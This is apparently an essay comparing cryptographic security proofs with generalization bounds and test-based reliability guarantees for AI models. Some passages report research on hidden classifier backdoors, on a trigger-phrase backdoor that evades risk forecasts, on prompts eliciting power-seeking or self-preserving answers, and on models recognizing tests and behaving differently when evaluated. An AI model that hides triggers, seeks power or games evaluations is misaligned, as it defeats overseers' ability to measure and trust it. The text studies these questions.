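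| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Error rate | 5.84% | 20.15% | 35.06% |
| DistilBERT, reviews | Huber loss | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2, reviews | Huber loss | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.152 |

All four bounds for the targets are below the largest possible value, whereas a norm-based bound for the same CIFAR-10 network exceeds 10²¹ percent. But the bound for GPT-2 is weak, even though GPT-2 has the lower test loss of the two language models. The Huber loss has a maximum of 0.18, which suggests that it is applied to one minus the probability given to the correct class. If so, a model that gives both classes a probability of one half scores 0.08. DistilBERT's bound of 0.059 is better than this, but GPT-2's bound of 0.152 is much worse. Bazinet and colleagues also bounded the error rates of both language models below 50 percent, the error rate of a coin toss.

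GPT-2's surrogate was a poor match, with more than three times the target's test loss. Bazinet and colleagues trained the surrogates for both language models to imitate the targets on the same unlabelled reviews that they later used to measure disagreement. This makes each surrogate agree with its target more often, but the formula then includes the surrogate's description length twice, once in the bound on its loss and once in the bound on disagreement. The search for the best total therefore favours very short descriptions, of about 2 kilobytes here, even if they raise the loss. The method also used a lot of data, about 2.8 million unlabelled reviews.

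A surrogate that is less accurate than its target loosens the bound in two ways, through its own error and through its disagreement with the target. The CIFAR-10 surrogate was wrong on about 15 percent of test images and the target on about 6 percent, so they must disagree on at least about 9 percent. The method adds the surrogate's error to the disagreement, so even with unlimited data it could not prove an error limit below about 24 percent for this pair. A better surrogate helps, but if it were as accurate as the target and had a tight bound of its own, people could deploy the surrogate instead.

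The tightest bounds in the study were 1.79 percent for MNIST and 17.36 percent for CIFAR-10. They came from training the surrogate on a random part of the labelled data and testing it on the rest, so the guarantee depends on a held-out test of the surrogate. For losses such as cross-entropy, where the unlabelled version usually gives vacuous bounds, the method needs held-out labelled examples, and one could use those to test the target directly.

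The same idea works better for comparing two versions of a model. Bazinet and colleagues compared DistilBERT and GPT-2 with quantized copies, which run faster and need less memory. They proved that the best 4-bit copies disagree with the originals on at most about 2 percent of inputs. A company that already trusts the original can replace it with the copy and know that the error rate will rise by at most about 2 percentage points, even though neither model has a non-vacuous compression bound.

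One way to extend Zhu and colleagues' guarantee from the student to the teacher would be to subtract the rate at which the two models disagree from the student's guaranteed accuracy. The teacher would then have a lower guarantee than the student, even though it is the better model. The models also sample their answers, so even two runs of the same model can disagree. Bazinet and colleagues suggest that their approach might extend to generated text but leave this to future work.

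### Optimized prompts and limited access to the data

Developers can also adapt a model by changing only its prompt. The prompt is then the whole description, and a language model can supply the code. It gives natural-sounding prompts higher probabilities and therefore shorter descriptions. Madras and colleagues report that Akinwande and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to prove bounds within a few percentage points of the test error for image classification with plenty of data.

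Madras and colleagues tried it with only 150 to 300 examples, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech. They shortened the description by first telling the language model what the prompt was for. Their best bound was for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which takes about 25 bits to describe. It limits the error rate to 46.8 percent with 90 percent confidence, while the measured test error was 11.2 percent. A longer prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics made fewer training errors, but it took about 120 bits and its bound was 163 percent. They acknowledge that even their best bound is probably too loose to be useful. That bound also assumes that Gemini had not already learned from the comments, which are publicly available.

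Another approach limits how much information training can take from the data. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) propose a method that changes a model's weights at random and uses the data only to decide which version does better. In the simplest form, each comparison has two possible outcomes, so b comparisons can lead to at most 2ᵇ different models, and b bits are enough to identify the tuned model however many weights change. The guarantee applies directly to the tuned model, with no need to compress it or find a surrogate.

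But a model can't learn much from so few bits. Labiad and colleagues tuned models on 7,473 school mathematics problems and considered 100 to 150 comparisons safe for a dataset of that size. With 150 two-way comparisons and a confidence level of 95 percent, their formula limits the gap between training and expected accuracy to 8.5 percentage points. In one experiment, 150 comparisons raised the test accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 80.0 to 82.9 percent. The bound is almost three times that improvement, so the guarantee is non-vacuous but doesn't show that tuning helped. Reducing the bound to 3 points would take about 60,000 problems. Labiad and colleagues give several examples with smaller bounds, but at a confidence level of only 50 percent.

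They also prove a limit on the effect of tampering. If an attacker can change one of the s individual votes behind each of b comparisons, the probability that this changes the final model is at most

3b / √(2πs)

With 150 comparisons and 7,473 problems, the bound is 2.08, which is vacuous because a probability cannot exceed 1. It falls to 5 percent with about 13 million votes, so it could be informative for a company that collects preferences from very many users.

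Developers can also freeze a language model and train only a final layer that sorts texts into classes. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) applies this to hate-speech detection with the open model Gemma-4-E2B and reports reasonably tight bounds. The bounds cover only the added classifier, not what the underlying model might write.

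## How far the comparison between reductions and generalization bounds holds

Loose security reductions and vacuous generalization bounds look like the same failure. Cryptographers have argued about theirs for much longer than learning theorists, so it is tempting to apply their lessons to proofs about trained models. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. What a guarantee tells us about a system is the number it gives at that system's size.
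2. Loose factors in the proof make that number trivial at the sizes people deploy.
3. A trivial number is no reason to trust the system.
4. What holds for reductions also holds for bounds on trained models.

If all four premises are true, a vacuous bound gives us no more reason to trust a trained model than a vacuous reduction gives us to trust an encryption scheme. The premises about numbers are mostly right. The comparison works well for how the proofs lose their strength, but badly for the remedies and for the evidence people can use instead.

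### The number and the quantity it limits

A guarantee can be numerically strong but measure the wrong quantity. In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme in which decrypting means finding square roots modulo N, a product of two large primes. He proved that anyone who can decrypt can also factor N. To factor N, they square a random number x modulo N and run the decryption program on the result. The square has four roots and is the same whichever one was chosen as x, so half the time the program returns a root that, combined with x, reveals the factors. The reduction therefore loses only a factor of about two.

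*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, recounts how Ron Rivest then pointed out that an attacker who tricks the owner into decrypting chosen messages can break the system far more easily. The attacker can run Rabin's reduction with the owner's software in place of the attacking program. So the premise needs to cover the quantity being limited as well as the number.

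Defenders of loose proofs object that a theorem can be valuable without giving a numerical guarantee. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, an MIT course lecture, describe a "win-win" in which either a scheme is secure or somebody has broken the assumption behind it. They quote Silvio Micali: "Either way, science wins." But the second outcome is a win only if the reduction is reasonably tight. If someone broke Regev's scheme at dimension 1,024, users would lose their security, and mathematicians would gain only a lattice algorithm far slower than existing ones.

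Other qualitative benefits, such as the warning about narrow noise in Regev's proof, help people choose a family of designs. But someone deciding whether to rely on a particular system still needs the numerical guarantee at its actual size.

### Does the number have to be trivial?

Calculation shows whether loose factors make a guarantee trivial, and tighter proofs can change the result. *Tighter Proofs for the SIGMA and TLS 1.3 Key Exchange Protocols* gave reductions that made the guarantee for TLS 1.3 nontrivial, and the best compression bounds for language models now limit the generalization gap to only 0.26 nats.

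*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) makes a stronger claim about learning theory. It reads Nagarajan and Kolter as having proved that, in deep learning, any uniform bound over a set of models fixed before the data must be vacuous, because such a set contains models that memorize noise. One bound in the survey limits the gap to

B × √( (2D × ln(mL²) + ln(1/δ)) / m )

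where B is the largest possible loss, m is the number of examples, and L measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the weights. D is the dimension of the set of allowed weights, which for a solid region is the number of weights. The theorem holds only for large enough m, but we can put in Dziugaite and Roy's network of 471,000 parameters and 55,000 images anyway. With L = 1, the formula allows a gap almost 14 times the largest possible loss. It would need D below about 2,500 to be non-vacuous.

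The survey is right about the set of all possible weights but wrong about fixed sets in general. The set of all models with a description under 36 kilobytes can also be fixed in advance. With ten million documents, the union bound limits the generalization gap of every model in that set to a tenth of the loss's range. Models that small can't memorize ten million documents. Also, Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns data they designed for the proof.

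### Trust and trivial numbers

A fact supports a claim only if we would be less likely to observe the fact when the claim is false. A vacuous guarantee holds for good and bad systems alike, so it can't help us tell them apart.

Finding even a loose reduction may be some evidence that a cryptographic scheme is soundly designed, because researchers can't find one for every scheme. This argument, which belongs to the dispute over qualitative support, is much weaker for learning theory. A bound based on VC dimension applies to every network with a given layout, including one trained on random labels, so the existence of the bound doesn't distinguish good networks from bad ones.

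A trivial bound is not in itself a reason for distrust. For full-domain-hash signatures, a better proof later closed the gap in the reduction, and no attack appeared. But ignoring such a gap can be dangerous. In *Another look at tightness*, Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2012) found weaknesses in network authentication protocols and in schemes that merge many tags into one, similar to the weakness of message authentication codes with many users.

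### What the two kinds of proof share

The table sets out the comparison on which the last premise depends.

| | Security reduction | Generalization bound |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | An attack's cost or chance of success | Average loss on new examples |
| Applies to | Every attacker within a budget | The average input from one distribution |
| Depends on | A problem that nobody has proved hard | How the examples were sampled |
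| Typical source of loss | The attacker picks a target after the solver has planted the challenge | Training picks a model after seeing the data |
| Remedy | Larger parameters | More data or a shorter description |
| Evidence when vacuous | Years of failed attacks | A held-out test |

Reductions and generalization bounds are most alike in why they are loose. In a reduction, the solver must plant its challenge before it knows which user the attacker will choose. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a learning algorithm chooses its model after seeing the sample, so the theorem has to control many models at once. Both proofs then multiply a small probability by the number of options. With a billion users, a limit of 2⁻¹²⁸ on an attacker's probability of success becomes about 2⁻⁹⁸. With a billion candidate models and 10,000 examples, the gap allowed at 95 percent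 confidence rises from 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Both guarantees are still useful at that scale, but a network with four billion 4-bit weights has 2 to the power 16 billion possible settings, which makes the generalization bound vacuous for the same number of examples.

Both proofs also cover cases of little practical interest. Most of the loss in Regev's reduction comes from covering attacks that take one step and almost never succeed. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* describes a counterpart in learning theory. Some bounds rely on stability, meaning how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. The standard analysis allows for any replacement and ignores the actual algorithm and data, so the resulting bounds are vacuous even for small networks. Estimating the stability numerically gives better figures, but no proof. The paper's own method computes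 a limit on how far one altered example could move the weights during a particular training run. That limit is sound for the sample at hand, but extending it to new data takes a further argument.

Each step of a long proof weakens the guarantee. These effects multiply in a reduction and usually add up in a generalization bound, but an error rate can't exceed 1, so even a few additions can make the bound vacuous. The bound for the GPT-2 review classifier, which was proved through a surrogate, was about 15 times the measured loss.

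In both fields, researchers can also change the scheme or model until the proof covers it. Gärtner raised the lattice dimension to about 35,800, and Zhu and colleagues trained a student model with a tiny adapter. The enlarged scheme does the same job as the smaller one, only more slowly, whereas the student is a different model that gives different and often worse answers. Some learning theorists therefore try to leave the network unchanged. This is the stated aim of *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), and Bazinet and colleagues do it by measuring disagreement.

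### Margins and the price of a remedy

Cryptographers can tolerate large losses in a reduction because they start from tiny probabilities. In a talk, Carlini (2021) shows a comparison by Evans of the attack success rates that different fields expect. In cryptography the rate is 2⁻¹²⁸, and a scheme counts as broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. For computer systems it is 2⁻³², and a system counts as broken at 2⁻²⁰. For machine learning it is 2⁻¹, or one half, and a defence counts as broken when attacks always succeed.

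Learning theorists need far tighter proofs than cryptographers do. Coron's reduction loses a factor of two billion and still limits the probability of forgery to about one in 800 million. But if a model's true error rate is 5 percent, a bound 20 times too high is vacuous, because it allows an error rate of 100 percent.

A loose proof is also usually easier to repair in cryptography. The work required for the best attack typically grows exponentially, or nearly so, with the size of the key, while the honest user's work grows much more slowly. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256, two versions of the most widely used block cipher, squares the number of possible keys but only raises the number of rounds from 10 to 14. Making up for Coron's loss in full-domain-hash signatures makes signing take about nine times as long, which is inconvenient but feasible. Lattice encryption is the exception, because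 the loss is very large and the lattice problem at the end of the proof is very easy.

In the usual generalization bound, the gap between error on the training data and error on new data shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times the data. The Amber collection would have to grow from 1.2 trillion tokens to 120 trillion, and a hospital with 10,000 labelled scans would need a million.

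There is a cheaper case, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls realizable. Suppose the trained model makes no mistakes on its m training examples. A model that is wrong on a share ε of new examples would get all m right with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). Applying the union bound as before gives

error rate ≤ (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If a compressed model fits its training data perfectly, the bound on its error has no square root, so ten times the data makes the bound ten times smaller. For a model described in 8,000 bits and trained on 450,000 examples, the bound is 1.2 percent, whereas the general bound allows a gap of about 8 points between training and test error. But compression usually prevents a perfect fit, so the tighter bound usually doesn't apply.

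Developers can also shorten the model's description. The gap is proportional to the square root of the description's length, so the student's adapter, which is about 15,000 times shorter than its teacher's, has a gap about 120 times smaller. This is the only remedy that has worked at the scale of language models, and the only one that changes the model.

### Different assumptions, different cases

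Nobody has proved that factoring or LWE is hard, so a reduction to either problem leaves the scheme's security uncertain too. *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (Wikström, 2019) adds that a party who breaks one cryptographic assumption can reduce trust in any other, presumably because people wonder what else that party can break. The quantum algorithm against structured lattices had some of this effect, although ML-KEM remains unbroken. Wikström thinks provable security is still sound if researchers choose assumptions with care, and also recommends combiners, which join several schemes so that an attacker must break all of them.

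A generalization bound assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution that future inputs will come from. It does not need a hardness assumption. This is better in one respect, because a developer can make the sampling assumption true for a chosen population by drawing from it at random, while nobody can make factoring hard. But cryptographers will hear about it if someone factors a 3,072-bit number, whereas a developer may not notice when users change what they ask and the sampling assumption stops being true.

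The comparison is much weaker when an attacker chooses the inputs. A generalization bound covers only the average error, whereas a reduction covers every attacker within a budget, including ones nobody has thought of.

A theorem by Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan shows the difference clearly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer can hide a backdoor in it. The company can then flip the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly. A customer who can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot efficiently tell this classifier from an honest one, so the two must have almost the same average error. A valid and tight bound on that average would therefore apply to both.

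### What remains when the proof is empty

AES has no reduction to a standard hard problem, and people trust it because attacks have failed. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, write that cryptanalysis of AES-128, a standard 256-bit elliptic curve and 3,072-bit RSA appears to have stabilized enough to support conjectures of 2¹²⁸ security. They criticize the usual formal version of these conjectures, that no faster attack exists. Faster attacks almost certainly exist, but they contain tables that nobody could feasibly compute, so a sensible conjecture covers only attacks that people can build.

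Cryptanalysts keep testing AES by attacking shortened versions of it. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. The previous attack tried all 256 values of one key byte before comparing its results with a precomputed table. The new one computes a fingerprint that doesn't depend on that byte, so it makes a single comparison instead of trying every value, and it recovers the byte in a later step. AES has been a standard for a quarter of a century, and that attacks are still making small gains against a weakened version is good evidence that the full cipher is strong.

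In *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, a talk on guarantees in machine learning, Szyller (2026) dismisses evidence from failed attacks because it gives no bound, and relying on it means assuming that no attacker will ever be better than the tester. Szyller contrasts this with cryptography, where breaking a scheme means solving a problem that nobody has managed to solve. The criticism of testing is fair, but the description of cryptography fits only schemes with tight reductions. The case for the security of AES, and of ML-KEM at its deployed size, is mostly that many capable people have tried to break them and failed.

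AI developers have no comparable record. AES is one fixed, published design, while companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may have weaknesses the old one didn't. Carlini (2022) points out that researchers had known since 2013 that small changes to an image can fool a network, but still had no good defence nine years later, even though image generation had improved greatly. Carlini contrasts this with symmetric cryptography, which had reached the point where "AES is basically perfect".

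For average error, however, machine learning has a better fallback than cryptography. If a model is tested on 10,000 fresh random examples, its expected error is at most 1.2 percentage points above its measured error, with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the model's size. The test therefore bounds the same quantity as the generalization bound that failed. Cryptographers can't run such a test because they can't draw a random sample of future attackers.

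The last premise therefore needs to be split into two cases. A vacuous bound on average error matters little to a developer, who can estimate that error with a test instead. For failures that are very rare or that attackers provoke, a developer usually has neither an informative proof nor a record of decades of failed attacks, and is therefore worse off than someone who uses ML-KEM.

### Cryptography as a model for AI guarantees

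Several researchers want to apply the method of cryptography to machine learning, whether or not particular bounds prove useful. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan propose that researchers define the task and the adversary, define what a trustworthy solution is, build one, and prove it trustworthy under a stated assumption. If researchers instead prove that no solution exists, they would weaken the definition or the adversary, or look for other assumptions.

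In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) apply much of this recipe to chatbots and agents. They define one game for normal use and another in which an attacker may tamper with the training data or the prompt. The attacker wins if the system's answer violates a condition φ, which represents being helpful and harmless. They prove that designers can split φ into separate conditions and handle each with its own module. They also prove that the current approach to keeping training data confidential conflicts with the system's usefulness.

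The difficulty is defining φ, the property to be guaranteed. In cryptography, a forged tag either passes the check or doesn't, but Villa and colleagues accept that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose assistant. Their example is a user who asks about the next meeting and is told that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. A proof that takes φ as given can still show that a design has no gap between its modules, but it can't give a numerical guarantee for a deployed assistant until somebody supplies a φ that a program can check. MIRI similarly judged in 2013 that specifying "friendliness" is much harder than specifying security.

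MIRI thought proofs were necessary for something as complex as friendly AI: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." This isn't true of security in general, since AES has held up without a proof that it is secure. MIRI's more modest claim, that proofs add confidence and complement testing, is easier to defend.

Cryptographers can combine guarantees by adding up the losses over the parts of a proof, as Hopscotch does. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds the theory of composition much less developed for AI, and says no framework combines a fine-tuned model's PAC-Bayes certificate with, for example, a guarantee about the accuracy of a document search. The union bound does combine them in simple cases. If the search fails on at most 3 percent of requests and the model fails on at most 2 percent of the inputs it then receives, the whole system fails on at most 5 percent of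 requests. But the model's certificate usually covers inputs like those in its training data, and the search engine supplies different ones.

*A perspective on AI safety*, a researcher's short personal note, suggests borrowing cryptography's use of explicit assumptions. Theorists would derive guarantees from stable empirical findings, such as scaling laws, which would play the role of hardness assumptions. Attackers would then test the assumptions directly, and when a defence broke, people could tell whether the algorithm or the assumption was at fault. This approach is sensible, but scaling laws describe average loss, so guarantees derived from them alone would also be about averages. A guarantee against attackers needs an assumption about the worst input, and nobody has yet found one for language models that has survived attacks for as long as the assumption that factoring is hard.

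Other people doubt that theorems are the right tool. In a discussion of *a brief case for theorems* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant lists crash tests, burglar alarms, banknotes and the control of nuclear launch codes, and can't think of a security field where proving theorems helps much. Someone replies with secure computer systems and cryptography as counterexamples, but the discussion also includes the view that proofs have mostly failed in deep learning.

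Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan warn students to "think differently", because AI is driven by experiment and computes with real numbers, while cryptography moves from theory to practice and computes in finite fields. They point to one difference that explains much of the contrast in results. Cryptographers specify a program and prove things about it, whereas a model comes out of training, and even a proof that the training ran exactly as prescribed doesn't show that the model is accurate or safe. Carlini said of research into fooling neural networks, "We are crypto pre-Shannon", referring to Claude Shannon, who gave secrecy its first mathematical definition in the 1940s. On that view, AI researchers should copy cryptography's definitions before they expect its numerical guarantees.

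## What testing a finished model can guarantee

Testing a finished model on held-out examples gives a proven limit on its expected error. This limit has no complexity term, however large the model is. The model can't depend on examples that played no part in training, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without the union bound.

### The test-set bound

Suppose a tester draws n random examples and the model gets k of them wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

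expected error ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

This form works for any loss with a limited range, which makes it needlessly cautious for a simple count of errors. For a count, an exact calculation is available. A model with true error rate p makes k or fewer errors with probability

sum over i from 0 to k of (n choose i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where (n choose i) is the number of ways to pick i examples out of n. This probability falls as p rises, and the upper limit on the error rate is the p at which it equals δ. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would have had a probability below δ.

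The table gives both limits for 10,000 test items at 95 percent confidence.

| Errors in 10,000 items | Measured error | Exact limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 200 | 2% | 2.25% | 3.22% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50.8% | 51.2% |

The exact limit helps most when the model makes few errors. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9999 percent widens Hoeffding's margin only from 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

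*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends that researchers switch to the test-set bound when reporting results. A bound computed from training data can use the same binomial formula, with δ × P(h) in place of δ, where P(h) is the model's weight under a code fixed in advance. For a model described in 8,000 bits, 0.05 becomes 0.05 × 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. In Hoeffding's form of the bound, this increases the margin for 10,000 examples from 1.2 to 53 percentage points.

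For reinforcement learning, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 10.9 points below the measured accuracy, although the bound used 456,285 training prompts. Testing the model on about 130 fresh problems, with one answer to each, would have given an equally small margin. Such a test would also have given a guarantee for the larger teacher model, for which the compression bound was vacuous. Zhu and colleagues use the same principle to bound accuracy on labelled data from a different source.

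### When labelled data are scarce

A model can't learn from the examples used to test it. With 30 labelled examples, a developer might train on 20 and test on 10. If the model gets all 10 right, the exact limit on its error is 26 percent. If the developer instead trains on all 30, and the model fits them perfectly and has a 5-bit description, the training-set version of the formula gives a limit of 19 percent. This advantage disappears once the description is longer than 8 bits, and even the prompt "Is this hate speech?" took about 25 bits.

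Foong and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, studied data sets of about this size. PAC-Bayes bounds are appealing here because the same examples can train the model and certify it. To find out how tight such bounds could be, they used artificial tasks with a single input number, simple enough that a computer could search for the best prior and the best form of the inequality. The resulting bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound, a commonly used test-set bound, but the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees. Few real tasks allow that much tuning, so the result is discouraging for anyone who wants a certificate from training data alone.

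Training-set bounds have other uses. Langford notes that they can sometimes directly motivate learning algorithms, and Dziugaite and Roy trained a network by minimizing such a bound. The surrogate method of Bazinet and colleagues also lets developers replace some labelled examples with cheaper unlabelled ones.

### One try and many tries

A test bounds only the quantity it measures, which for most benchmarks is accuracy on a single try. A company that builds a model into an automated process may need it to be right every time. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four tries in a row right 89 percent of the time, and twenty in a row 54 percent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because some questions are harder for a model than others, so consistency has to be measured separately.

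Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. They reached 100 percent when one success in a family was enough, so they mostly had the ability but didn't use it reliably.

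The 85.8 percent doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The effective sample is also smaller than 544 questions, because the questions form 136 families and variants of one question aren't independent. Even if the families were a random sample of some population, Hoeffding's margin for a model's consistency would be about 10 points.

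### No failures in n trials

If a model fails with probability p on each use, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 3/n. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

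A million trials without a failure put an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. If people use the model a billion times a day, that bound allows 3,000 expected failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show it. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day, the testers would need three billion trials without a failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion about software like that used in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rates such software needs. For systems whose failure could bring down an airliner, a common target is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating this by testing takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli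 also rejected the workaround of running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The combined failure rate can be calculated from the individual rates only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that takes about as much testing as the combined system would.

The objection applies equally to layers of safeguards around an AI model. Two filters that each miss one harmful answer in a thousand might together miss one in a million if their failures are independent, but they could still miss one in a thousand if the same unusual wording gets past both.

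Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in terms of prediction. Suppose we start with no preference among possible failure rates and then see a system run for time t without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time s without failing is then

t / (t + s)

After a million clean trials, the chance of another million clean trials is one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a thousand. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the system can start from a more favourable assumption, but the confidence then comes from those reasons, not the test.

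AI developers can test much faster than aircraft makers because a model can run many trials at once. At a billion uses a day, three billion trials is only three days of use, and at one cent each they would cost 30 million dollars. Checking the answers is harder. If an automatic checker misses half of all failures, the true limit on the failure rate is twice what the formula gives. If it also wrongly flags one good answer in 100,000, people have to review 30,000 false alarms.

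### Extrapolating to rare behaviours

A single answer shows only whether the model failed that time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful answer. The second method can detect a probability of one in a million without sampling the failure.

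Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For each of the ten highest scores, they calculate the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods, suggests that the logarithm of this share should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to these ten points and extend it to queries rarer than any in the test.

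For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 percent of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 0.1 percent have at least 10⁻⁴. Making the queries ten times rarer multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the threshold is about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, for the top 0.01 percent and about one in 60 for the top 0.001 percent. A company that tested 1,000 queries could then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the dangerous behavior about once in 60 attempts.

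Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst one among up to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average across all settings, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten in 86 percent of cases. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

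These forecasts mostly concerned one specific harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce the keyword more than half the time. In another experiment, they generated 100,000 different instructions for an assistant and forecast how often these would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast frequency was off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

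Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was very dangerous.

The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they aren't guarantees. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent, or three million failures a day at a billion uses a day. The forecast can be far more precise because it assumes that rarer queries continue the pattern of the ten worst in the test. A failure with a separate cause can break that pattern. For example, if a backdoor is triggered only by a certain phrase and no test prompt contains that phrase, the backdoor has no effect on the ten highest scores.

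Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by six. They expect the method to work over longer ranges but couldn't check, because that would have required millions to billions of queries. They suggest that developers also run the method on live traffic and update the forecast as new queries arrive.

### When the test is no longer a random sample

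All the limits above depend on the same sampling assumption as a generalization bound, and that assumption can stop being true after the test. Suppose a model fails on 0.5 percent of ordinary requests and 20 percent of requests in a rare language. If requests in the rare language make up 1 percent of the total, the model's overall error rate is about 0.7 percent. If they grow to 10 percent, the overall rate rises to about 2.5 percent, although the model hasn't changed.

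If the inputs change after the test but no kind of input becomes more than r times as common as it was in the test, the error rate can rise at most r-fold. The test sets no limit on the error rate for inputs that had no chance of appearing in it. Testing again on a new sample, drawn from the changed inputs, solves this, though it takes a much larger sample for rare errors than for common ones.

Users who search for failures are a more serious problem. A request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts looks harmless in a test, but someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting what they want. Jones and colleagues cite a finding by Hughes and colleagues that the share of harmful requests that succeed grows predictably with the number of attempts. A persistent attacker also learns from each refusal and rewrites the request, which neither the 3/n rule nor the forecasts account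 for. A guarantee against inputs chosen by an attacker requires a different kind of proof, called a robustness certificate.

Reusing a test also weakens its guarantee. If developers score 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 questions and keep the best, the union bound raises Hoeffding's margin from 1.2 points to only 2.2. The margin grows much faster if each score influences what they build next. A score on 10,000 questions has 10,001 possible values, so 150 rounds can lead to 10,001¹⁵⁰ different models, and the margin becomes 26 points. If the developers learn only whether each new version beat the previous one, as in the tuning method of Labiad and colleagues, the margin after 150 rounds is 7.3 points.

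These figures describe the worst case, and honest developers may do far less damage. But the questions now effectively serve as training data, so the guarantee again needs the complexity term that the test was supposed to avoid. Publishing the questions online can have the same result if later models memorize them, as Qwen2.5 apparently did with MATH-500.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave differently in the two situations. A larger test doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures more precisely how the model behaves when tested.

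*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The paper reports the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a random real one, which would be 50 percent for guessing. It ranged from 76 to 89 percent, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The writing style of the model in a transcript also affects the scores. All the models rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than others, so Li and colleagues corrected for which model wrote each transcript.

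*EvalDetectBench* measures whether a model can recognize tests when asked, and a model may have that ability without using it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of each of six models, even though nobody had asked the models to tell them apart.

Cryptographers' idea of advantage shows how much this ability could matter. A model's failure rate in use could exceed its failure rate in tests by at most a if nothing could tell tests from real use with an advantage above a, because a larger gap would let the failures themselves tell the two apart. But a score of 89 percent means that, at some cut-off, the model flags at least 53 percentage points more of the tests than of the real conversations. For tests like these, the argument would therefore allow the two failure rates to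 differ by 53 points or more, which is too much for a useful guarantee.

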